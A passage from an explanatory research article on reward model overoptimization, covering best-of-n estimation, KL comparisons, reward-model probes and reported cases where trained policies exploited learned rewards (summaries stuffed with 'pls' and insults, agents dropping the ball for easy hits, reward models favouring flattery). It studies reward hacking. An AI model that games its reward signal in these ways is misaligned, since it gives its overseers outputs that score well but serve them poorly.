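ROUGE is also limited because the summary with the highest possible score is the reference summary itself. Labelers comparing the reference with an identical copy would have no reason to prefer either, so perfect optimization of ROUGE would give a preference rate of 50 percent, below the 61 percent that the smaller PPO policy reached. The reward models did not have this limit because they had learned from comparisons in which labelers could prefer another summary to the reference.

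At 2,048 samples, the experiment reached only 6.6 nats of KL divergence, so it did not test the reward models under the much stronger optimization that PPO can apply.

### Estimating the whole curve from one set of samples

One way to measure best-of-n is to run it many times, have people judge the winners, and average the results, but each run uses n samples to produce one judgment, and measuring another value of n means starting again. Hilton and Gao describe a more efficient estimator. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper about an OpenAI system that answers questions by searching the web, derives it in full.

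Draw N samples, with N at least as large as n, and sort them from the lowest reward model score to the highest. Then consider every possible group of n among them. The sample in position i wins a group if the other n−1 members all come from the i−1 samples below it. There are C(i−1, n−1) such groups, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and C(N, n) groups in total. The estimate of best-of-n quality is the average true quality of the samples, weighted by how often each one wins:

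estimate = Σ [ C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n) ] × (true quality of sample i)

Suppose a model writes five summaries of a post and a careful reader rates each from 1 to 7. The reward model ranks them well, except that it puts a poor summary first. The table gives the weights for each n.

| Position by reward model score | Reader's rating | Weight, n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
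| Lowest | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second lowest | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second highest | 6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Highest | 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| **Estimated quality** | | **4.0** | **4.4** | **4.1** | **3.6** | **3.0** |

Five ratings are enough to trace a curve that rises and then falls. The estimate is unbiased for every n, but it depends on fewer samples as n approaches N, and on just one when n = N. Researchers therefore average it over many questions or posts.

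The estimator still needs a true rating for every sample that could be selected, which is expensive if people supply the ratings. *WebGPT* instead used scores from a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the data. These scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. *WebGPT* predicts that they will become too high at larger n, because selection will eventually exploit errors that the two models share.

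### Why equal distances can mean unequal optimization

Stiennon and colleagues compared PPO and best-of-n policies that earned the same average reward. Labelers judged the policies' summaries to be similar in quality, but the PPO policies had moved further from the supervised model.

The paper reports this in two sentences and doesn't show the data. Its list of training comparisons may indicate which policies the researchers matched. Labelers compared best-of-8 with PPO at 3.8 nats 752 times, best-of-64 with PPO at 9.4 nats 218 times, and best-of-512 with PPO at 19.0 nats 216 times. If the two policies in each pair had similar average rewards, PPO had moved about three to four times as far as best-of-n.

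In OpenAI's experiments up to 2022, including those on summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per post to reach the same divergence, so a million samples would cover only about 17 posts. PPO generated a million summaries to train a policy that can then summarize any post. Hilton and Gao conclude that best-of-n makes better use of a small KL budget, but that reinforcement learning needs less computation to reach larger divergences.

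The post gives the 10-nat figure as a rule of thumb and shows no curve for it. Both final policies of the summarization project moved further than 10 nats.

Later in 2022, *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* confirmed the difference between the two methods, using a gold reward model to score outputs. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. The paper concludes that researchers should not use KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize.

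Part of the reason is that a policy can change a great deal without affecting its reward. Suppose that at ten places in a summary the supervised model is equally likely to use either of two equally good wordings. A policy that always uses the first has a KL divergence from the supervised model of 10 × log 2, or 6.9 nats, which is more than that of best-of-2,048. Its summaries are no better or worse. PPO can accumulate such changes because each update starts from the policy produced by the last one. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Best-of-n always samples from the original model and changes its output only by selecting on the score.

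In theory, a KL penalty should remove changes to the policy that don't increase the reward. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward has the highest average score possible at its KL distance from the original policy, so best-of-n can't score higher at the same distance. PPO's extra distance must therefore come from imperfect training, which Ziegler and colleagues had already observed on their positive-text task.

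Even perfectly trained policies at the same distance can differ in quality, as the earlier example with three possible summaries shows. In that example, the reward model scored a rare, bizarre summary at 4, although its true value was −2.

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Share of bizarre summaries | Mean model score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 0.67 | 0.8% | 1.02 | 0.97 |
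| Optimal policy with a KL penalty, β about 0.67 | 0.67 | 12% | 1.21 | 0.47 |

These divergences are exact. With only three outputs there are many ties, so the formula would give 1.2 nats for best-of-8, almost twice the true figure.

The penalized policy depends on the size of the error. The bizarre summary scores 3 points more than the good one, so its odds relative to the good one rise by a factor of exp(3/0.67), or nearly 90. Best-of-8 uses only the ranking, so it makes the top-ranked bizarre summary about eight times as likely, and would do the same if the reward model had scored that summary 1.1 or 400.

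The reward model's average score is a better common measure than distance because both methods try to raise it. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* plotted the gold score against the trained reward model's score and found that the two methods looked more alike, though they matched only roughly. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the reward model's score for the same gain in gold score, but it later reached a higher peak gold score. The two policies in the three-summary example also have fairly similar scores but very different true values. A rise in score from common good summaries is worth more than the same rise from a rare summary that the reward model greatly overrates.

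*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites later proofs that best-of-n is asymptotically equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL constraint. These proofs describe an ideal policy in a limiting case, so they don't predict how far a particular PPO run will drift or how it will respond to one large error in the reward model's scores.

### Exploitation at large n

Best-of-n limits how quickly a reward model's errors can affect the selected outputs, but it doesn't remove those errors. In the three-summary example, the mean true value peaks at n = 8. At n = 512, best-of-n selects the bizarre summary 40 percent of the time, and the mean true value has fallen to −0.20, below that of the starting model.

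Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that with an imperfect reward model, the quality of best-of-n responses can decline once n passes a threshold. They also tested this on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems with known answers, so they could measure accuracy without human judges. As n increased, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's score continued to rise. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K. The pattern that Stiennon's team found with human labelers therefore also appears when the true reward is whether the answer is correct.

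*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) explains the trade-off with a bound. Let ε be the rate at which the reward model misjudges pairs of ordinary outputs from the starting model. Best-of-n can make any output at most n times as likely, so the loss from misjudged outputs is at most about n × ε. A small n keeps this loss low but may fail to find a good output. The best n balances the two risks, and it can be larger when the reward model is more accurate.

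To stop the loss from growing, they also propose drawing N outputs and picking one at random from the top 1/M, instead of taking the top one. In the three-summary example with M = 8, the top eighth is almost entirely good summaries, and the bizarre one makes up 0.8 percent of it however many summaries the model writes. Drawing more samples then does no harm, but beyond a certain point it brings little benefit.

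The two papers differ on whether plain best-of-n is good enough. Huang and colleagues find that it can fall short of the best achievable result even with a well-chosen n, and they propose a more elaborate method that penalizes straying from the starting model. Sriraman and Block find plain best-of-n close to optimal. They disagree because they measure quality differently. Huang and colleagues use the average true reward, which a rare but terrible output can greatly lower. Sriraman and Block use the win rate, which counts a terrible output as one loss, the same as a slightly inferior one.

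The preference rates from Stiennon's labelers are also win rates. If one summary in a hundred had been abusive nonsense, the win rate would have dropped by about one percentage point at most, well within the margin of error of most of these comparisons. Win rates are reasonable for finding where typical quality peaks, but rare failures can become common enough to matter before the win rate starts to fall.

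## Tests of the reward models themselves

Researchers can also look for a reward model's errors by giving it inputs for which they know the right answer and checking its scores. This doesn't require training a policy or selecting outputs. It takes much less compute than PPO training, and it could reveal an error before a policy exploits it.

### Four causes of a low game score

Ibarz and colleagues list four possible reasons why an Atari agent trained on a reward model scores badly. The reward model may not fit the labels, or the agent may fail to maximize the predicted reward. If people supplied the labels, they may have made random mistakes or wanted something other than a high game score.

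Using a program to label clips by the game score rules out the last two causes. To check the first, the researchers took an agent and its reward model from the end of a successful run. They summed the predicted reward and the game's true reward over stretches of 25 steps and of 1,000 steps, then plotted each stretch as a point. If the two rewards agree except for their scale and zero point, all the points lie on a straight line.

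With synthetic labels, the points lay reasonably close to a line in most games, especially over 1,000 steps. The reward models had apparently learned the games fairly well. Their main weakness was in predicting the size of rewards, because comparing rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 and 100.

However, the plots did not reveal the risk of collapse on frozen reward models. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model trained on synthetic labels agreed well with the game score, yet a new agent exploited a frozen reward model from a successful run of the same game. The plots cover play by an agent that was already doing well, so they include little of the behaviour that a new agent might discover.

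The reward model's training loss was even less informative. A tie adds at least log 2, or 0.69, to the loss however good the prediction is, so the researchers compared each game's loss with the lowest value its labels allowed. The loss was fairly close to this minimum in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where many pairs were ties, but more than four times the minimum in Enduro. Yet new agents exploited the frozen reward models in the first two games, while the Enduro agents did not collapse and outscored the human expert.

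Points in Enduro build up with speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by one point. The labeling program marks one as better, and the reward model can't predict which. The model did learn to recognize crashes and other events that affect the final score much more. Its poor fit to the labels was harmless here because the errors involved only small differences in score.

### Rewards at the wrong moment

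The plots over 25 steps were less accurate than those over 1,000 steps, and Ibarz and colleagues connect this to exploitation. Suppose a reward model gives every reward five steps too early. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere in a stretch, one in five will land in the wrong 25-step stretch, but only one in 200 in the wrong 1,000-step stretch. The 1,000-step plot would therefore look nearly perfect even though every reward is mistimed.

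Whether an agent can exploit the mistake depends on what happens when it undoes the rewarded step. The table returns to the example of the agent that walks up to a key and picks it up, and compares the true reward with two reward models that both reward the agent for approaching the key.

| Event | True reward | Early reward, taken back on retreat | Early reward, kept on retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
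| Approach the key | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Back away from it | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Take the key | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total for approaching once and taking the key** | **1** | **1** | **1** |
| **Total for approaching and backing away ten times** | **0** | **0** | **10** |

The agent can exploit only the reward that it doesn't lose when it backs away from a key. A competent agent rarely backs away, so its clips contain little evidence of how much reward it should lose for doing so, and a plot of its play would not show how the two reward models differ.

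### What the human labelers taught

Reward models trained on human labels agreed poorly with the game score in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong and Breakout, the labelers prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. This sometimes made dropping the ball worthwhile for the agent, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labelers punished deaths, which do not lower the game score, and the agent became passive.

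Random mistakes by the labelers, who erred in 5 to 10 percent of comparisons, also played a part. To estimate their effect, Ibarz and colleagues made the labeling program err at various rates without changing its criterion for good play. Errors at the human rate did little harm in most games but seriously reduced scores in Montezuma's Revenge. One likely reason is that most pairs of clips in that game contain no points. If only one pair in ten was informative, a 10 percent error rate would produce about as many misleading labels as there were informative pairs.

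The labelers' preference for hitting the ball was a consistent mistake, like the 2019 labelers' preference for copied summaries, so more labels from the same people would not have corrected it. Each condition was run only once, so the results don't show how often labelers make this kind of mistake.

### Altered summaries

Summaries have no game score to plot the learned reward against, so Stiennon and colleagues built pairs in which one summary was meant to be clearly better. They counted how often each of their two final reward models scored that summary higher. Random guessing would be right half the time.

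| Intended better summary | Intended worse summary | 1.3-billion-parameter model correct | 6.7-billion-parameter model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | The same, with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| Title of the post | Title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Title of the post | The title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
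| Reference summary of an embarrassing story | The same, plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

The reward models clearly relied on more than word counts. Both nearly always detected when roles had been reversed, an edit that changes who did what but leaves almost every word in place.

The larger model was better on most tests but much worse at rejecting a repeated title. Two thirds of the time, the smaller one preferred a summary with an unnecessary "What should I do?" These were summaries of posts from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. Most of the dataset is posts about relationships, which often end with such a question, so the model had probably learned to reward it in any summary.

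The policy at 250 nats, trained against an earlier reward model of the smaller size, put "pls" near the end of every summary. It may have been exploiting a similar preference for requests, although the paper doesn't make this connection. If so, the probe would have given a hint of the exploit but little sign of the misspellings and insults that came with it, since researchers can only probe for errors they have thought of.

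In a further test, labelers made small improvements to summaries, and other labelers chose between the original and edited versions without knowing which was which. The paper's main text and appendix give slightly different results, and the figures here come from the appendix.

| Type of improvement | Smaller model prefers the edit | Larger model prefers the edit | Labelers prefer the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
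| Made the summary longer | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| Made the summary shorter | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| All edits | 81.2% | 83.7% | 85.6% |

Overall, the larger model preferred the improved summary nearly as often as the labelers did, with a gap of less than two percentage points. When the improvement shortened the summary, the gap was ten points, which is evidence of a bias towards length. The overall figure doesn't show this because most of the edits made summaries longer. The labelers also chose the improved summary more often when it was the longer one, so the reward models' bias can only be measured by comparison with the labelers' choices.

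The bias toward longer summaries also appeared in ordinary summaries. In pairs written by the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, labelers picked the longer summary 56 percent of the time, while the larger reward model picked it 60 percent of the time and the smaller one 62 percent. Summaries were limited to 48 tokens, which restricted how far a policy could exploit this bias.

### Accuracy on the trained policy's summaries

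The most direct way to test whether a reward model still works after a policy has been trained against it is to compare its judgments with labelers' judgments on that policy's output. Stiennon and colleagues measured this agreement on pairs of summaries from their larger supervised model and from the policy trained from it. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so a reward model couldn't reach high agreement just by favoring the better model's summaries. The margins are one standard error.

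| Who was compared | Pairs from the supervised model | Pairs from the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model and a labeler | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 62.3% ± 2.1 |
| Smaller reward model and a labeler | 67.5% ± 1.1 | 57.4% ± 2.0 |
| Two labelers | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 60.4% ± 5.9 |

The larger reward model's agreement with labelers fell by seven points, while agreement between labelers fell by ten. When people disagree more about which summary is better, even a perfect reward model will agree with them less, so the seven-point drop does not by itself show that training had moved the policy to summaries the model scored inaccurately.

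A simple calculation separates the two effects. Suppose each labeler picks the better summary with probability p, and the reward model picks it with probability q. Then

agreement between two labelers = p² + (1 − p)²

agreement between reward model and labeler = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The measured rates give p = 0.82 and q = 0.81 on the supervised model's pairs, and p = 0.73 and q = 0.77 on the trained policy's pairs. By this estimate, most of the drop came from harder comparisons and only a little from a worse reward model. The estimate is rough because it assumes that every pair is equally hard and because few labelers judged the same pairs from the trained policy. Moving the labelers' agreement by one standard error in either direction puts q anywhere from 0.72 to 0.91, so the reward model might have become clearly worse or might have improved.

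A test on a trained policy's output can mislead in another way, according to *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026). One experiment used school maths problems. An answer succeeded if it was correct and its final number appeared in a box, but a separate checker judged only the box. The researchers measured how often the checker scored a successful answer above a failed one, counting ties as half.

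Before training, 16 percent of the failed answers had the box, and the checker's score was 0.92. After training, 96 percent had it, and the score fell to 0.51, close to chance. The checker still detected missing boxes almost perfectly, but the policy had mostly stopped making that mistake. If a share s of failed answers has the box, a checker that detects missing boxes perfectly scores 1 − s/2, which gives 0.92 before training and 0.52 after.

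Something similar may have happened with the summaries. If the trained policy nearly always includes the main point of a post, a reward model that is good at spotting a missing main point has fewer chances to use that skill. A drop in agreement on a trained policy's output therefore does not prove that the policy exploited the reward model. Cieślak and Łubiński found that retraining the checker only on the new outputs can even make the checker worse, because those outputs contain too few examples of the old mistake.

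### Which inputs affect the score

A different approach is to find out what a reward model responds to. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image where a small change most affects the score. The researchers used the maps to guess what the reward model might be doing, then tested the guess with images they made by hand.

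In one task, an agent in a small grid earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a reward model directly on these rewards, which is easier than learning from human comparisons, and the model's scores closely matched the true ones. But a saliency map suggested that the model was ignoring where the block had been before the agent moved. It had learned to return 0 whenever a goal block was visible and 1 when none was, which works because an agent standing on the block hides it.

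Tests with handmade images confirmed this. The reward model gave a score close to 1 when the block was removed, although the agent had reached nothing, and a score close to 0 when there were two blocks and the agent had successfully reached one of them. An agent could easily have exploited the model if the environment had contained an object that deleted the goal blocks.

The method also revealed a shortcut in Atari games. In Seaquest, the reward model responded mainly to the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns points. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to help, and the reward model responded to the ball. The Seaquest result supports the earlier teams' decision to black out the score.

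Michaud and colleagues found it much harder to predict how these mistakes would affect a policy. When they put two goal blocks in the grid, the reward model's scores were badly wrong, but a policy trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, because the scores were still higher on a goal than elsewhere. In Seaquest, removing the display made the predicted reward very noisy, but a policy trained on it still reached 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward.

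Saliency maps show how much the score changes but not whether the change affects a policy. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the best policy the same, while a tiny change that swaps the top two outcomes can alter it completely. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) addressed part of this problem by converting a learned reward into a simpler one with the same best policies and plotting that instead.

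### A distance between reward functions

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores such harmless differences. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It relies on an older result about potential shaping, which gives every state s a number Φ(s) and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Shaping never changes which policies are best, because what the agent gains by reaching a state it loses again on leaving. The early reward for approaching a key that the agent has to give back on retreat is an example, with γ = 1 and Φ equal to 1 beside the key and 0 elsewhere.

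EPIC first subtracts an average over states and actions that cancels any shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards on a set of moves and converts it to a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. In the key example, the harmless early reward would be at distance 0 from the true reward, while the exploitable one would be at a distance above 0.

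The researchers tested EPIC in a simulated maze, where they knew the true reward. They measured distances on moves from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of both. They also trained new policies on each reward. A policy trained on the true reward got a return of −5.2, where closer to zero is better.

| Reward function | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixed moves | True return of a new policy |
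|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage", built to fool the test | 0.017 | Under 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Among the learned rewards, a small distance corresponded to a good policy. The distance also revealed a problem that the original policy's score did not show. The policy trained alongside the reward learned from demonstrations scored −5.4, but a new policy trained on the finished reward failed. McKinney and colleagues later found the same kind of failure in their own tasks.

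Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. On random or expert moves, it measured as closer to the true reward than any learned reward did, because the random and expert policies almost never went near that spot, but a policy trained on Mirage did go there. Only the mixed moves, which included wandering on the far side of the wall, revealed the problem.

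Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on how much true return a policy can lose if it is optimal for the learned reward:

loss ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is large enough that the best policies for the true and learned rewards never make any move more than K times as often as it occurs in the test data. If either policy makes a move that is missing from the data, no finite K exists and the bound gives no guarantee. In any test on fixed data, a small measured error guarantees little unless the data covers what an optimized policy will do.

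EPIC's wide coverage is also a weakness, because its averaging step combines states that may never follow one another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward can be inaccurate on such transitions because it was never trained on them. EPIC also requires the true reward or a good substitute for comparison, so it is most useful for testing learning methods on tasks where researchers already know the true reward.

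### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Most later tests of language reward models measure accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model picks the better answer. In the invented example with three summaries, the policy exploited the reward model despite its high accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that during training, the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs, which may look quite different from the answers in a benchmark.

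*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness in best-of-n sampling. In the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer from four, in subjects such as maths, factual accuracy and safety. Across 113 reward models used for best-of-16 sampling, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on other tasks. Best-of-16 sampling moves only about 1.8 nats from the starting model, so the result shows that accuracy is quite informative under light optimization.

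The benchmark was much less useful for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained policies on 17 reward models and found that very low scores predicted poor results, but models scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models barely helped because they came from a different base model than the policy. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but "not sufficient". They reported the best checkpoint from each run, so their results could miss a policy that improved and later collapsed.

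*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. The two scored within a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. When the researchers trained the same policy on each, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other's performance collapsed.

The researchers then had another language model check the reasons the reward models gave for their correct choices. On one benchmark, 59 percent of these reasons were unsound for the reward model that led to the collapse, compared with 40 percent for the other. For example, a reward model might prefer a kind reply to a distressed user because the reply contained bullet points. Accuracy doesn't measure this flaw, since the choice is right, but a policy can learn to add bullet points without being kind. The comparison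 covers only two reward models, and the reasons a model writes may not determine its choice.

The length bias from 2020 has also persisted in a changed form. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used a language model to make correct answers to maths problems wordier. An older reward model was much more likely to prefer a correct answer over a wrong one if the correct answer was long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

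Correcting for such biases changes benchmark accuracy little. When Fein and colleagues removed the part of the models' internal signal that tracked length, the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same question fell from 0.10 to 0.04, but average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that all the models it tested preferred the longer option in a task about ethics, yet adjusting for length changed their accuracy by at most three percentage points. Such a bias can still matter when a policy is trained against the reward model.

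The top model on RewardBench 2 also favoured flattery. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the model favoured that answer on 31 percent of the questions it otherwise got right. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting for length alone may push a policy towards flattery or displays of confidence, because reward models tend to favour several such features at once.

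## Reports of exploitation from robots and larger language systems, 2019 to 2022

DeepMind and OpenAI also used learned rewards to train a robot arm to stack blocks and language models to summarize whole novels, answer questions, and follow instructions. Teams building such systems usually fixed an exploited reward model and continued their work. Their papers describe the exploitation in a few sentences and seldom include the comparison that would rule out other causes.

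### Delusions in a robot's reward model

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, trained a DeepMind robot arm to lift and stack objects using a reward learned from human sketches. An annotator watches a video of the robot and draws a curve beneath it, from 0 to 1, that rises as the robot gets closer to finishing the task. A green band at the top marks success. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way, and the curve shows when the robot made progress, unlike a choice between two clips.

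Annotators agreed about which frames of a video were better but used the scale differently, so the reward model learned from rankings within each video. Take two frames x and y, with sketched values s and predicted rewards r. If s(y) is more than 0.2 above s(x), the loss is

max{0, r(x) − r(y) + 0.1}

The loss is zero only when the model scores the better frame at least 0.1 higher than the worse one. If it scores the worse frame 0.50 and the better one 0.55, the loss is 0.05. A second term, with ten times the weight, pushes successful frames above 0.9 and all others below 0.7.

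The finished reward model then scored the team's entire archive of robot experience, including videos of other tasks. The policy was trained only on this archive, a method called batch reinforcement learning, and controlled the real arm only after training. A policy could therefore finish training on a faulty reward before anyone saw the result.

In the early rounds, policies often exploited what Cabi and colleagues call "delusions", high rewards for undesired behaviour in situations that the sketches did not yet cover. An annotator then sketched some of the videos that showed the delusion, and the team retrained the reward model and trained a new policy. Each task typically needed two or three such rounds. Stiennon and colleagues cited this work in 2020 as a case similar to their own overoptimized summaries.

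The paper doesn't count the delusions or describe a particular one, and no run kept the reward model frozen while the rest of the process continued. It shows three stacking policies from successive rounds. The first picked up the green block and dropped it, the second tried to stack it, and the third succeeded. But the three policies had trained on about 82, 94 and 100 percent of the data, so the later ones had more experience as well as a better reward model.

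In another test, the researchers kept the reward function fixed and changed only the training data. A policy trained on the whole archive lifted the green block in 8 of 10 ordinary trials, while one trained only on videos of the lifting task never succeeded. A robot can fail completely even with a good reward model, so clumsy behaviour isn't enough to identify a delusion.

Correcting the reward model also took little human effort. In a task that required inserting a USB key into a port, a person refined the reward model while the policy was learning. Training began with 100 sketched demonstrations, and with about 65 more sketches the robot passed 80 percent success within eight hours. A team that wanted a working robot had little reason to test what would happen without the additional sketches.

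### A book summarizer that got worse

Labelers needed over 12 hours to read a book, so they couldn't compare thousands of book summaries directly. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues instead had a version of GPT-3 summarize passages of about 600 tokens, then summarize groups of those summaries, repeating this until one remained. They trained a reward model on labelers' comparisons of summaries at each level and used it to train the policy.

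The project also had a fairer baseline than the 2020 summarization study, which had compared its policies with models trained on Reddit users' summaries. Here, the same labelers wrote the example summaries and made the comparisons. Optimizing the reward model clearly helped, at least on short passages. On passages from the start of books, a policy trained on 10,000 examples and 10,000 comparisons significantly outperformed one trained on 20,000 examples, even though a comparison took only about a third as long to collect as an example.

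The final 175-billion-parameter model wrote noticeably worse book summaries than its predecessor, even though it had trained on more labels from all levels of the process. Wu and colleagues think the main cause was probably something other than overoptimization. The reward model's loss and accuracy on the lower-level tasks hadn't become significantly worse.

The researchers suggest several other causes. They had done little tuning at this size because of the cost. Labels were noisier at the higher levels, where labelers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. Summarizing passages made up only about a third of the training tasks but roughly 90 percent of the steps in summarizing a real book. These causes don't explain very well why more data made the model worse, and the researchers couldn't rule out a bug or random variation between runs.

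The researchers acknowledge that, despite the accuracy check, the reward model might still have generalized badly to the policy's new summaries. The model's scores for those summaries would have been more informative, just as the predicted reward was informative for the Atari agents whose game scores collapsed.

The appendix contains a stronger hint of exploitation. The researchers considered starting each round of reinforcement learning from the previous round's policy and measuring the KL penalty from that policy. But the policies lost variety, and at one point the model "really favored" summaries that opened with "[X] reflects". The team therefore started each round from the latest supervised model. If the reference point moves every round, a policy can end up much further from the supervised model than the penalty in any single round would allow.

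The reward model may have overrated that opening, as an earlier one overrated "pls" and misspellings. But reinforcement learning can also settle on one of several equally good openings even if the reward model makes no error. "Reflects" is a natural word in a book summary, and the trained policy's best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir uses it. Scoring the same summaries with different openings would have distinguished between the two explanations.

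Some errors would have survived even with a perfect reward model. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance, but the model wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, so once that text was itself a set of summaries containing the mistake, an accurate summary would repeat it and deserve a good rating.

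### Reinforcement learning compared with reranking

Two question-answering projects each optimized a single reward model with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, also called rejection sampling or reranking. In *WebGPT*, a version of GPT-3 searched the web through a text browser, collected quotations, and wrote answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5). The baseline was a model trained only to imitate people using the browser.

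With 175-billion-parameter models, labelers preferred best-of-64 answers to the baseline's 68 percent of the time, and preferred the reinforcement learning policy's answers to the baseline's 58 percent of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, best-of-64 should beat the reinforcement learning policy about 61 percent of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than using best-of-64 alone.

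Exploitation is one possible reason. Most of the reward model's comparisons came from the imitation model and from best-of-n, so it had seen few answers like those of a policy trained with reinforcement learning. *WebGPT* offers three other explanations for the gap between the methods:

- Best-of-64 uses much more computation for each answer.
- It can visit many more websites and judge afterwards which ones were useful.
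- Reinforcement learning has settings that need tuning, and best-of-n doesn't.

The preference rates can't separate these explanations, and the paper doesn't report which method's answers the reward model scored higher.

The researchers vouch for their second reward model's predictions of labelers' preferences only when they had not used reinforcement learning against a reward model. This suggests that reinforcement learning led to answers that both models misjudged, though the paper gives no figure for this.

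The researchers closed much of the initial gap between the reinforcement learning policy and the imitation baseline by tuning the baseline's training time and sampling temperature. Without this tuning, reinforcement learning would have appeared considerably more useful than it was.

DeepMind's GopherCite answers questions and supports its answers with passages quoted from web pages. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained it from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model and about 33,000 rated pairs. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported by the quotation, with 90 percent confidence intervals. Natural Questions consists of short factual questions, while ELI5 questions ask for explanations.

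| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, one answer | 50.4% ± 7.7 | 36.4% ± 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% ± 7.5 | 46.3% ± 7.5 |
| Supervised model, best answer by reward model | 80.0% ± 6.1 (of 64) | 57.9% ± 7.4 (of 64) |
| Reinforcement learning, best answer by reward model | 74.8% ± 6.7 (of 64) | 66.9% ± 7.0 (of 16) |

When the reward model picked the best answer, reinforcement learning seemed to worsen results on Natural Questions and improve them on ELI5. The differences were 6 answers out of 115 on Natural Questions and 11 out of 121 on ELI5, so neither is good evidence of a real effect. The ELI5 comparison also uses different numbers of samples.

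Menick and colleagues chose 16 samples for ELI5 because that number did best in their tests. A drop in quality from 16 to 64 samples would be a sign of overoptimization, but with evaluations this small it could easily be noise.

Loss of variety could also explain why the two methods combine poorly. If a policy gives nearly the same answer 64 times, the reward model has almost nothing to choose from, however accurate it is. *WebGPT* mentions this possibility alongside overoptimization, and GopherCite's training traded some variety for a higher expected reward.

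The scores from GopherCite's reward model still helped separate good answers from bad ones among the answers it had selected. When the system declined the 30 percent of questions where its answer scored lowest, the share of good answers among the rest rose to above 90 percent on Natural Questions and above 80 percent on ELI5. Severe exploitation would have put many bad answers among the highest-scoring ones, but milder exploitation could have gone unnoticed.

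### InstructGPT's losses on standard tests

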